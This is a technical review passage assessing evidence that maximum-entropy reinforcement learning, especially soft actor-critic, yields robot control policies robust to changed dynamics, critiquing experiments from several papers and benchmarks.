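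Eysenbach and Levine don't state whether the agents sampled their actions during the test, but the set-up implies that they did. Every test episode began in the same state, and the simulator adds no noise, so the MaxEnt agent would have produced 100 identical episodes if it had used only its mean action. Instead, the puck took many routes. The result therefore doesn't apply to agents that use the mean action alone, which is how many users deploy them.

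For the same reason, the standard agent's 100 episodes are nearly identical. They show that its route crossed the barrier, which is unsurprising because the barrier was placed across the direct line to the goal.

A barrier off to one side could have reversed the result by stopping some of the MaxEnt agent's pushes and none of the standard agent's. Using many routes improves the MaxEnt agent's worst case, but it does not make the agent better at getting past barriers in general.

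In three of the six experiments (the barrier, the button and the navigation task), Eysenbach and Levine call the MaxEnt policy robust because some of its strategies still work. Partial success is consistent with their definition of robustness, which uses the expected return, but it is less useful for a robot that has only one attempt or that breaks something when it fails.

### False readings and knocked pucks

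In the button task, a simulated arm has up to 151 steps to press a button. In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine say they moved the box holding the button closer to the robot or farther away. According to the appendix, they changed the agent's observations so that the button appeared to have moved when it had not.

In the main text's version of the test, the agent sees where the button has moved and can reach for it there. In the appendix's version, the agent receives a constant false reading of the button's position, so a deterministic agent aims at the wrong spot every time, while a random one may hit the button by accident. The appendix's version therefore favours randomness more. One can still describe the false reading as a change in dynamics, since the button responds at a different place from the one the agent observes.

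The comparison is clean because 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks, rounds a temperature of $10^{-100}$ to zero, which removes the entropy bonus. The small number of episodes is a weakness. If an agent pressed the button in 7 out of 10 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 35% to 93%.

Eysenbach and Levine returned to the pusher task and knocked the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents at every temperature did well without a knock, but only the one with the highest temperature coped with the larger knocks. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the temperature determines the size of the robust set. The experiment doesn't measure that set, because it averages over random directions rather than finding the worst one. In their own appendix on rewards, moreover, the robust set shrinks as the temperature rises.

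After the knock, the physics are the same as in training and the agent can see where the puck is. It needs to know how to push from an unusual position, but it does not need a second route as it does with the barrier. An agent that acts more randomly in training sees more of these positions, so this result fits the argument that noise gives the agent practice at recovering.

Eysenbach and Levine did not check this explanation by testing the mean action, or by training an agent with equally noisy actions and no entropy bonus. Varying the temperature alone can't show whether the explanation is correct, because in SAC the temperature changes both the final policy and the data the agent learns from.

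### The worst position for the hole

The peg task comes closest to the definition of robustness, because each agent faced the change that was worst for it. Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst hole position with CMA-ES, a method that tries a batch of candidates, keeps the most harmful ones and draws the next batch near them. When the hole could move by up to 1 cm, both agents nearly always succeeded. When it could move by up to 1.5 cm or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt agent did, and at larger distances both failed. According to a 2021 blog post about their paper, the MaxEnt agent succeeded 95% of the time for moves of up to 2 cm, while the standard agent "almost never succeeded".

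This is the strongest result in the paper. The success rate is high as well as better than the baseline's, and an unlucky hole position can't explain the standard agent's failure, since both agents were tested at the worst positions a search could find for them. A search can miss the worst position, especially when outcomes are noisy, as they are for a stochastic policy. But with only a few coordinates to search, that error is probably small compared with the gap between 95% and almost zero.

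It is less clear how the MaxEnt agent succeeded. Eysenbach and Levine observed that it took many routes to the hole and attribute its success to this. But repeated tries could also explain it, since an episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends as soon as the peg is in, so the agent can miss and try again. If random movement near the hole gave it a 5% chance of success on each try, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 independent tries. A standard agent that repeats the same wrong movement would not benefit from extra tries.

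Trying again after a miss is useful in this task, and MaxEnt training may well be a good way to learn to do it. Retrying would help much less if a miss damaged the peg or ended the episode. The paper also doesn't report whether the agent observes the hole's new position, or which temperature or algorithm the standard agent used, so the peg experiment is weaker evidence about entropy specifically than the barrier experiment is.

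### Noise added after training

If random actions help, a designer could train a standard agent and add noise afterwards. Eysenbach and Levine test this idea in the navigation task. The agent starts near the top left corner of a plane and has 48 steps to reach the bottom right. It loses 10 points for each step in one of the red regions. (The formula in the appendix also rewards distance from the point (8, 4), which is presumably the goal, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

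The MaxEnt agent learned to act predictably in the first half of the episode, while passing the red regions, and more randomly in the second half. When Eysenbach and Levine added an L-shaped obstacle, this agent often found a way around it, while the standard agent always collided with it. With independent Gaussian noise added to its actions, the standard agent could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the red regions.

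The experiment shows that the MaxEnt agent adjusts its randomness to the state, which constant noise can't do, but not that the agent needs an entropy bonus to be robust. The standard agent was trained without the noise, so it had no incentive to keep a safe distance from the red regions. An agent trained with the noise from the start might have done so, but the paper doesn't test one. Eysenbach and Levine also give no success rates or temperature for this task, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

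### Heavier bodies and trained adversaries

The most practical question is how MaxEnt RL compares with algorithms designed for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine chose two from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), who describe them in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Both methods train the agent together with an adversary that interferes with its actions. In PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability. In NR-MDP, the motors carry out a mixture,

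$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\eta)\,a_{\text{agent}}+\eta\,a_{\text{adversary}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength. At $\eta=0$ the task is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Tessler and colleagues prove that PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas NR-MDP may require a random one. A random policy can therefore be the best response to an adversary even without an entropy bonus. The implementations that Eysenbach and Levine compared with SAC build on DDPG, an older algorithm with a deterministic actor, so they can't represent the best policy in every NR-MDP problem.

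Eysenbach and Levine used the benchmark of Tessler and colleagues, in which simulated bodies have different masses from those in training. The bodies were HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Eysenbach and Levine ran SAC at a low temperature of 0.0001 and at a higher one, with plain DDPG as a baseline. They conclude that SAC at the higher temperature is at least competitive with the adversarial methods and perhaps better. In the first version of the paper, from 2021, they state that they do not aim to show that MaxEnt RL is the better robust method, and the blog post does not include that claim either.

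SAC is also a newer algorithm than DDPG, so its advantage might have little to do with entropy. Eysenbach and Levine address this in an appendix by giving the adversarial methods some of SAC's other features. They tried three modifications:

- widening all the networks to 256 units, the size that SAC used;
- adding a second critic and taking the lower of the two estimates;
- raising the exploration noise from 0.2 to 1.0.

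None of the changes improved the adversarial methods much overall. But on Hopper, PR-MDP with wider networks outperformed every other method, including MaxEnt RL, at large masses. SAC's original advantage on that task was therefore due at least partly to network size.

The second critic generally made results worse. Eysenbach and Levine suspect that the lower estimate weakened the adversary, which learns from the same critics. If so, the result is weak evidence about how much a second critic helps SAC, which has no adversary. They applied the changes to the adversarial methods and not to plain DDPG, where this problem would not arise. They also did not build an adversarial method on SAC, which would have kept the base algorithm the same.

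Comparing SAC at two temperatures tests the effect of entropy more directly, because the rest of the algorithm stays fixed. Even then, a higher return at a changed mass does not necessarily mean that the agent is better protected against the change. Suppose one agent gets a return of 10,000 at the normal mass and 6,000 with a heavier body, while another gets 5,000 and 4,500. The first agent has the higher return at both masses, and therefore the higher worst-case return, but it loses 40% of its return while the second loses only 10%. The first agent's advantage comes from learning the original task better. Entropy can produce such an advantage by improving exploration, which would be useful, but none of the three arguments for robustness relies on that mechanism.

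Theory also gives little reason to expect entropy to help against a heavier body, because the added weight affects every action alike. If higher temperatures help here, better learning is at least as plausible a cause as the adversarial game.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that users must still choose the temperature. In the pusher and mass experiments, they could compare temperatures by testing agents in the changed environment. A designer who doesn't know what will change can't do that. Return in the training environment is a poor guide, since agents at every temperature did well on the pusher task until someone knocked the puck.

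## Experiments that vary the entropy or the kind of change

Testing whether entropy itself makes an agent robust requires keeping the algorithm fixed, varying only the entropy bonus and trying more than one kind of environmental change. Ashlag and colleagues come closest to this design. In their experiments, policy entropy helped agents cope with small scattered obstacles but helped much less when a wall blocked the main route. Other work suggests that the benefit may not come from the bonus for future randomness, which distinguishes MaxEnt RL. In tasks that need precise actions, this bonus can prevent an agent from learning at all.

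### Scattered obstacles and walls

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in the top left corner of an empty eight-by-eight grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. It can step forward, turn left or turn right. Some agents had no entropy bonus, some had one for policy entropy and some had one for state entropy. All learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that, unlike SAC, learns only from data its current policy collects.

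The state-entropy bonus is an extra reward for visiting unusual states. For each state in a batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the other visited states. A large distance means the agent seldom goes there, so the bonus is larger. In MiniGrid, the distance depended on the agent's position and the direction it faced.

The two bonuses have no common scale, so equal coefficients would not make the comparison fair. For each bonus, Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest coefficient that lowered the return on the empty grid by less than 5%. The comparison therefore shows how much robustness each bonus gives for a small loss of return. A larger policy-entropy coefficient might have given more robustness, but with a larger loss.

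They trained each kind of agent with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes after three changes:

- a vertical wall six tiles long, in a random column;
- seven blocked tiles in random places;
- a goal in a random place.

The result of such a comparison can depend on the time limit, because an agent that wanders will often reach the goal eventually. Ashlag and colleagues therefore plotted the success rate for every episode length. With the wall, the state-entropy agents did significantly better than both the policy-entropy agents and the agents without a bonus. With the seven blocked tiles, the agents without a bonus did poorly, and both bonuses helped, but policy entropy helped slightly more. When the goal was moved, which changes the reward rather than the dynamics, both bonuses helped again, but state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old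 one.

A likely reason is that random actions get an agent around a small obstacle quickly but around a large one very slowly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent stuck behind an obstacle moves one tile sideways with probability 0.2 at each step, and otherwise moves back towards its usual row, or stays put if already there. On average, it takes 5 steps to get past a single blocked tile, but 135 steps if the nearest gap is three tiles away, because the policy keeps returning it towards its usual row. An agent that already uses several routes doesn't have this problem.

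### The barrier in the pusher task

Ashlag and colleagues also repeated Eysenbach and Levine's pusher experiment with a similar barrier. They trained the agents with PPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and measured state entropy from the puck's position alone. State entropy again gave substantially more robust behaviour than policy entropy.

This weakens the earlier result, in which a MaxEnt agent often got past the barrier. Policy entropy can produce several routes, as it did in 2021, but it doesn't do so reliably. The source of the disagreement is unclear because the two experiments differ both in how they treat entropy and in how they choose its coefficient. The usual versions of A2C and PPO reward randomness in the states used for the current update, but their value estimates leave out the entropy of later states, which SAC's critics include.

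The state-entropy agents also had a small policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. To check whether this bonus explained their robustness, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for another 2 million steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its policy entropy fell a lot, but its return, state entropy and performance after the change stayed about the same. An agent can therefore keep several routes without acting very randomly at each step, because a few random choices early in the episode may be enough to select one.

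State entropy was also hard to estimate from few episodes in the pusher task. Ashlag and colleagues kept the total at 32 episodes per update but varied the size of the groups within which they estimated the entropy, retuning the coefficient for each size. With small groups, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy. The return in the unchanged environment was about the same for every group size, so a designer would not notice the problem without testing the agent in a changed environment.

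As the state-entropy coefficient increased, the success rate with the barrier rose and then levelled off. Ashlag and colleagues link this plateau to their theorem that the robust set approaches a limit as the temperature rises. However, that theorem is about changed rewards, and their theorem about dynamics doesn't cover a solid wall. A simpler explanation is that an agent that already spreads its visits over all the good routes gains nothing from a higher coefficient. Ashlag and colleagues did not run this test for policy entropy.

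All these results are average success rates. The pusher barrier blocked the best route, which is close to the worst place for an agent with a single route but not necessarily for the other agents. Even so, this is much stronger evidence about entropy than a comparison of SAC with a different algorithm, because the experiment used 25 training runs and the agents shared a base algorithm.

### Learning several policies

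The idea that one MaxEnt policy may not cover enough routes predates the proof about dynamics. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) trained an agent to solve the same task in several distinct ways. Its method, SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), gives the agent a label at the start of each episode. The agent earns a bonus when the label can be inferred from the states it visits, but only if its return is close to the best available. It therefore learns a different good solution for each label.

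In a changed environment, the agent tries the solutions one after another and keeps the one that works best. If it knows five routes and only one is still open, it finds the open route after three tries on average and can then use it every time. A policy that picks one of the five routes at random on each attempt succeeds a fifth of the time, however long it continues.

Kumar and colleagues report that SMERL was more robust under various test conditions than earlier methods that encourage diverse behaviour. But the agent can learn from failed attempts at deployment, which the theorems about MaxEnt RL do not allow. A robot that breaks when it fails could not use this method safely. Kumar and colleagues also leave open how many solutions an agent needs.

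### Varying only the temperature

Comparing temperatures gives clearer evidence when the agents perform equally well before the change. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the one-legged Hopper at several temperatures and tested them under disturbances. The table shows the policies' average scores in the easiest test, a mid-range test and the hardest test.

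| Temperature | Easiest test | Middle of the range | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The scores in the easiest test are close together, so better learning of the original task probably doesn't explain the later gap. The two highest temperatures in the table did clearly better in the middle of the range. But raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference there, and the score was lower at 0.5 than at 0.4. The standard deviations of these mid-range scores are between 0.33 and 0.38, so some of the differences could be noise.

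Massiani and colleagues attribute the benefit to the number of safe actions the agent keeps available. This resembles the argument that an arm trained with noise learns to keep the puck away from the edge of the table. Keeping more safe actions available would help against disturbances that push the robot off course, but it is no reason to expect the robot to have a second route when a wall blocks the first.

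There appears to be no study from 2026 that varies only the temperature and then tests a fixed policy on changed dynamics. The closest is *Tracking Drift* (2026), which presents a method that adjusts the entropy weight as the environment changes during training. Widening the weight's allowed range from between 0.0001 and 1 to between 0.00001 and 2 raised the "drop area", where lower is better, from 0.19 to 0.25. These agents keep learning after each change, so extra randomness can help them find a new solution, a benefit that a fixed policy doesn't get.

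### Two student projects on driving

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology test SAC in driving simulators. Their evidence is limited because the projects were small and neither thesis reports enough independent training runs.

Polovina (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*, trained SAC on a simulated four-lane road with 20 other vehicles, using either one of four fixed temperatures or SAC's automatic temperature adjustment. He then varied the number of vehicles from 10 to 130, and in a harder test also cut the road to two lanes and made the other drivers aggressive. The table gives the lowest and highest crash rates across the four traffic levels.

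| Temperature | Crash rate, four lanes | Crash rate, two lanes and aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 64–71% |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 4–16% |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 10–16% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Automatic | 0–2% | 0–3% |

The agent with the lowest temperature performed by far the worst, but it had also learned the original task badly. Its failure may therefore show that SAC needs some entropy to learn, not that entropy protects a well-trained agent. The result at a temperature of 0.9 is more interesting because that agent earned less reward in training than the one at 0.2, yet crashed less and earned more reward in the harder test.

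Polovina trained five models at each temperature but tested them as one agent by averaging their five actions at every step. If each model samples its action independently, averaging reduces the variance of the noise to a fifth. This would help the most random agent most, which would skew the comparison. It also leaves only one combined agent per temperature, so the thesis can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Polovina also writes that the agent at temperature 0.001 had a crash rate of zero or near zero in the first test, which contradicts the thesis's table.

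The other thesis, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Ortal, 2023), compares two target entropies in the city simulator CARLA. The agent with the lower target did better on the training map, while the agent with the higher target did better on one new map and about the same on another. Each agent had one training run, which was too short to converge, and ten test runs per map. Ortal warns that longer training could change the conclusion, so the result is very weak evidence about the effect of entropy.

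### Noisy readings and smooth policies

Entropy may also affect how strongly an agent reacts to what it observes. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. They used the Lorenz system, a set of three equations, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a pattern that changes over space and time.

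They trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy levels, including zero, and gave the agents exact readings during training. In the tests, they added random noise to the readings. They measured robustness by the relative increase in cost,

$$\frac{J_{\text{noisy}}-J}{J},$$

where $J$ is the cost with exact readings and $J_{\text{noisy}}$ is the cost with noisy ones. If noise raises the cost from 100 to 130, the result is 0.3. This measure can favour a poor agent. One whose cost rises from 200 to 220 scores better, at 0.1, but is still worse to use. (The printed training objective adds entropy to a cost that the agent minimises, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

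On the Lorenz system, the agents became more robust to noise as the entropy level rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, robustness to noise improved up to an intermediate entropy level and then got worse, particularly at the highest level.

The entropy bonus shrank steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training, after which every agent had the same ordinary objective rather than a MaxEnt one. If the bonus made the final policies more robust, it therefore did so by leading training to a different solution, perhaps one that an agent without the bonus would have missed.

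Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference in the neural networks. They first multiplied the norms of the network's layers, where a norm measures how much a layer can enlarge its input. The product limits how far the mean action can move when the reading changes. For example, if the norms are 3 and 2, an error of 0.1 in the reading moves the mean action by at most 0.6. On both systems, this product roughly followed the robustness results. As entropy increased, the product kept falling on Lorenz, but on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it fell and then rose.

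Their other measure relates to flat minima. Training searches for weights with a low loss, and a minimum is flat if small changes to those weights barely raise the loss. Researchers in supervised learning have linked flat minima to better performance on new data. Calculating flatness directly takes a lot of computation, so Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to the weights. They summarized the matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The less robust agents tended to have more states with a very high trace.

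The trace has a weakness as evidence of flatness. For a Gaussian policy with one action, a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ that depends on the weights $\theta$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathcal I=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Doubling $\sigma$ therefore cuts the trace to a quarter even if the mean action stays the same. Since an entropy bonus encourages a larger $\sigma$, a lower trace may only mean that the policy is more random. Comparing the numerator alone would be a better test. The correlations also come from only two systems and five entropy levels, so they can't establish that smoother networks caused the robustness.

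Most importantly, a gentle response helps against noisy readings but can hurt when the dynamics change. In the linear example with the puck and the target line, the ordinary controller pushes the puck back by 0.618 times its distance from the line. The next table compares it with a gentler controller that pushes the puck back by half the distance.

| Environment | Average cost, push of $-0.618x$ | Average cost, push of $-0.5x$ |
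|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Readings with added noise of variance 1 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| Constant extra push of 1 | 5.24 | 6.67 |

The gentler controller does better with noisy readings and worse with the constant push. If entropy makes policies smoother, as Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest, it could make an agent more robust to noisy sensors but less robust to a constant push, such as from a tilted table.

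### Whether future entropy matters

SAC rewards randomness in the current state through the actor update and in later states through the critic target. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested whether SAC needs both. Their version called SACLite keeps the actor update but removes entropy from the critic, so the target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a').$$

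In a large set of experiments, SACLite roughly matched or beat SAC in both performance and the robustness of its policies. Yu and colleagues recommend either SACLite or SACZero, which keeps the entropy reward but shifts it so that its average is zero.

They found that the entropy reward is especially problematic in tasks where an episode can end early. When entropy is positive, every extra step earns a bonus, so an agent may put off finishing the task. When entropy is negative, as it often is with continuous actions, every extra step incurs a penalty. At a temperature of 0.2 and an entropy of −6 nats, the penalty is 1.2 per step, or 120 over 100 steps without discounting. An agent might then learn to fall over early. SACZero removes this effect on average.

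This ablation can help explain why MaxEnt agents are robust. SACLite does not maximise the MaxEnt objective, so theorems about that objective do not apply to it. But its critic still samples the next action from the noisy policy, so it still learns that a path near the edge of the table is dangerous. If SACLite is as robust as SAC to changed dynamics, training with noisy actions is a better explanation than the game against an adversary. Testing this would require comparing the two algorithms on the same barriers and altered masses, and measuring the randomness of their actions.

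That last measurement matters because a policy can remain random even when the temperature is zero, which removes the entropy bonus. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports experiments on Atari games with the entropy terms removed from both the actor and the critic. Several new versions of the algorithm still performed well, but the older discrete version of SAC did not. When the new versions made ten actor updates at a time instead of one, their policies became substantially more random. These experiments did not change the games after training.

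### Tasks that need precise actions

The reward for future randomness can also draw an agent away from states where only a few actions work. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a task of two decisions. In each, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other choice leads to a bad one. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

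An ordinary agent goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. At a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt agent values the two states as follows.

| State | Reward for acting well | Entropy (nats) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

In the good state the agent has to stay within a tenth of the range, which reduces its entropy by 2.30 nats compared with the bad state. This reduction outweighs the good state's reward advantage of 2, so the exact MaxEnt policy chooses the good state only 43% of the time. SAC did worse and ended nearly all of its episodes in the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good state.

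SAC's Gaussian policy contributes to the failure. It must be very narrow to avoid the penalty of −20, which further lowers its entropy in the good state. Based on the means and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report, the gap between the two soft values grows from 0.3 to about 0.9, although they calculate 1.2. More training would not solve the problem, since SAC is already optimizing the given objective. Lowering the temperature would solve it. With exact policies, the good state has the higher soft value at any temperature below about 0.87.

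Avoiding the good state could be sensible if the motors were unreliable, because the bad state would have the higher average reward if they missed the narrow range more than 9.5% of the time. So the same preference that makes a MaxEnt agent keep away from the edge of a table makes it fail here. But the exact MaxEnt policy barely depends on the size of the penalty for a miss. If the penalty were −200 instead of −20, a miss rate of only 1% would be enough to make the bad state better. A robust method would respond to that change, but the soft value of the good state would stay practically the same.

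Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. Some actions there continue to the original next state, while the rest end the episode. By adjusting the number of actions of each kind and the reward for ending, they can make the MaxEnt policy at the chosen point follow any distribution, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. Doing this at every point can make the MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task. The loss therefore has no general limit, though the proof doesn't show how often such traps occur.

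Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in realistic control problems. With five training runs each, SAC did worse than PPO at driving a vehicle along a curve at speed, keeping a quadrotor drone on a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and controlling the Hopper. On the quadrotor task, SAC learned quickly when a simplified model had it control only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to set the speed of all four rotors. PPO succeeded in both cases.

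To see whether entropy was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of critics that left out future entropy. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its track, the ordinary SAC critics gave high values to a broad range of actions, including one that took the vehicle further off course. The critics without entropy favoured a small range of actions that would bring it back. PPO had learned to brake and steer within that range.

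They then used both sets of critics in a modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt. For each state, it samples several actions and compares the values the two sets assign to them. If the values are similar, the actor uses the ordinary SAC critics. If not, the actor uses the critics without future entropy, which makes its update the same as in SACLite. The table gives the average returns, including those for soft Q-learning (SQL), an older MaxEnt algorithm.

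| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| SQL | −2,715 | −6,083 | 2,998 |
| SQL-AdaEnt | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

The remedy improved both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor and made little difference on the Hopper. Because the base algorithm stays the same, this is better evidence about entropy than the comparison of SAC with PPO. The results vary widely, though, with standard deviations on the vehicle task of 868 for SAC and 725 for SAC-AdaEnt. If these figures also come from five runs, the improvement is only about 1.5 standard errors. SAC's automatic temperature adjustment helped on the vehicle but worsened performance on the quadrotor, perhaps because it sets one temperature for every state.

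The similarity test is also flawed because it uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, which hardly changes when all the values are large and have the same sign. If one set of critics gives two actions values of −100 and −101 and the other gives −101 and −100, they rank the actions in opposite orders, yet the similarity is 0.99995. Subtracting the average from each list first would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics reliably becomes too hard when there are many actions.

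None of these tests changed the environment after training, so they measure the drawbacks of entropy but not its benefits. A designer has to weigh both, because a temperature high enough to protect a walking robot from shoves might prevent a quadrotor from learning to fly. The following table lists the measured effects and the strength of each experiment's design.

| Change | Measured effect | Strength of design |
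|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | Both kinds of entropy help, policy entropy slightly more (Ashlag and colleagues) | Strong: same algorithm, 25 seeds |
| Wall across the route | State entropy helps much more than policy entropy (Ashlag and colleagues) | Strong: two tasks, 25 seeds, but average success only |
| Moved goal | Both help, state entropy more (Ashlag and colleagues) | Strong, but a change in reward |
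| Various test conditions, with several tries | Several distinct solutions beat earlier diversity methods (Kumar and colleagues) | Moderate: the agent learns from failures at deployment |
| Disturbances to the Hopper | Higher temperatures mostly help, but not steadily (Massiani and colleagues) | Moderate: similar scores in the easiest test, large spread |
| Noisy readings | More entropy helps on one system; on the other it helps, then hurts (Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues) | Moderate: ten agents per level, but no change in dynamics |
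| Traffic, lanes and drivers | Very low temperature does worst, automatic temperature does best (Polovina) | Weak: student project, one combined agent per setting |
| New city maps | Mixed (Ortal) | Very weak: student project, one unfinished training run per setting |
| Future entropy removed from SAC | Similar or better performance and robustness (Yu and colleagues) | Strong on performance: large ablation; less direct on changed dynamics |
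| No change, precise control needed | Future entropy appears to lower returns (Zhang and colleagues) | Moderate: same base algorithm, but widely varying results |

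## Soft actor-critic as the baseline in robustness benchmarks

Many papers on robust reinforcement learning include plain SAC only as a baseline to outperform. They show how much performance an ordinary MaxEnt agent loses when the dynamics change, and how much of that loss a purpose-built method can prevent. They provide much less evidence about how entropy affects robustness, because they don't compare SAC with a less random version of itself.

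### A common benchmark

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 algorithms under the same 220 changed conditions. Six were standard algorithms, including SAC and PPO, and 14 were designed for robustness. They trained each agent in the normal environment, unless its method called for a varied or hostile one, and then kept its policy fixed for the tests. They trained each algorithm five times and ran 20 test episodes per condition. On the walking and running tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

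On the Hopper, the main tests change gravity, body shape or motor strength, one at a time, by 10% to 40% in either direction. Another set includes motors that stay at 80% of normal strength, weaken slowly or vary in a cycle, and a 60-newton push that lasts 12 steps and recurs every 250 steps. A final test combines changes in friction (0.38 to 1.06 times normal), mass (0.81 to 1.17 times) and motor strength (0.84 to 1.14 times) with 119-newton pushes, noisy motors and delayed commands. Chen and colleagues report this combined test, the most realistic one, only for the strongest online method and the strongest offline method. Neither is plain SAC, and both fell below half of their normal score.

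Chen and colleagues plot SAC's scores but do not give numbers for its rank or loss. SAC with domain randomisation was the best online method under changed dynamics. The closest published figure for its advantage is an average gain of 6.6 points over the base algorithm (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6), but this averages two methods that alter the training environment, only one of which builds on SAC.

Unlike plain SAC, domain randomisation also trained the agent on the kinds of change used in the tests. On the Hopper, it varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, and the main tests change the same three properties. The mildest tests are therefore at the edge of the agent's training range. The larger changes go beyond that range, so its lead is not just memorisation. However, a designer who doesn't know what will change could not choose the training variations so well.

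The benchmark's main comparison is between all the robust methods and all the standard ones. The robust group scored higher throughout, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, so its scores fell by 5.2 points more than the standard group's. This comparison is weak evidence about SAC because four of the six standard algorithms learn offline, from a fixed dataset.

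### A robust set inside the critic

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, changed SAC's critic so that it plans for the worst dynamics within a KL budget. (DR stands for "distributionally robust" here, although other papers use the same name for SAC with domain randomisation.) The new critic replaces the average soft value of the next state with the lowest average that an adversary can produce by changing the next-state probabilities, as long as their KL divergence from the training probabilities is at most $\delta$:

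$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\sup_{\beta\ge 0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

This is the exponential over next states from risk-sensitive control, with $\theta=1/\beta$. The algorithm finds the $\theta$ that matches the budget instead of fixing it in advance. $V$ still includes the entropy bonus, and the actor update is the same as in SAC.

The adversary's budgets in the experiments are large. For example, the risky push is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.5$, the value used for the pendulum task, the adversary can raise the chance of failure from 10% to 49.5%. This lowers the push's worst-case value from 9 to 5.05, so an agent would prefer a safe push worth 8.

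Both DR-SAC and the SAC baseline learn offline, from a fixed dataset. The formula needs many possible next states for the same state and action, but a dataset of continuous motor commands almost never contains more than one. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates plausible next states. A second network estimates the best $\beta$ for every state and action, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each. On LunarLander, a task of landing a simulated spacecraft, training DR-SAC took 36 minutes, compared with 16 for SAC.

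The pendulum's simulator is deterministic, so a KL set around its next-state distribution contains only that distribution. With a perfect model of the dynamics, DR-SAC would therefore reduce to SAC, and no finite budget would cover a longer pendulum. The adversary can choose among different distributions only because the VAE produces a spread of next states. DR-SAC can still make the agent usefully cautious, but its guarantee doesn't explain its results on this task, just as Eysenbach and Levine's theorem doesn't explain their results.

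Cui and colleagues mostly report the gap between the two algorithms, not SAC's loss from its own normal score:

| Task | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | DR-SAC 35% better |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC earns 240, all others below 180 |
| LunarLander | Engine power reduced by 30% | DR-SAC earns 9.8 times as much |
| HalfCheetah | Damping of the back joints changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC stays above 6,300, SAC falls below 5,950 |

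Rewards in the pendulum task are never positive, so a 35% improvement means a smaller penalty, such as −130 instead of −200. The ratio of 9.8 depends on how close SAC's return was to zero. If DR-SAC earned 196, a SAC return of 20 would give a ratio of 9.8, and a SAC return of 10 would give 19.6. On HalfCheetah, where returns are far from zero, the gap is only about 6%.

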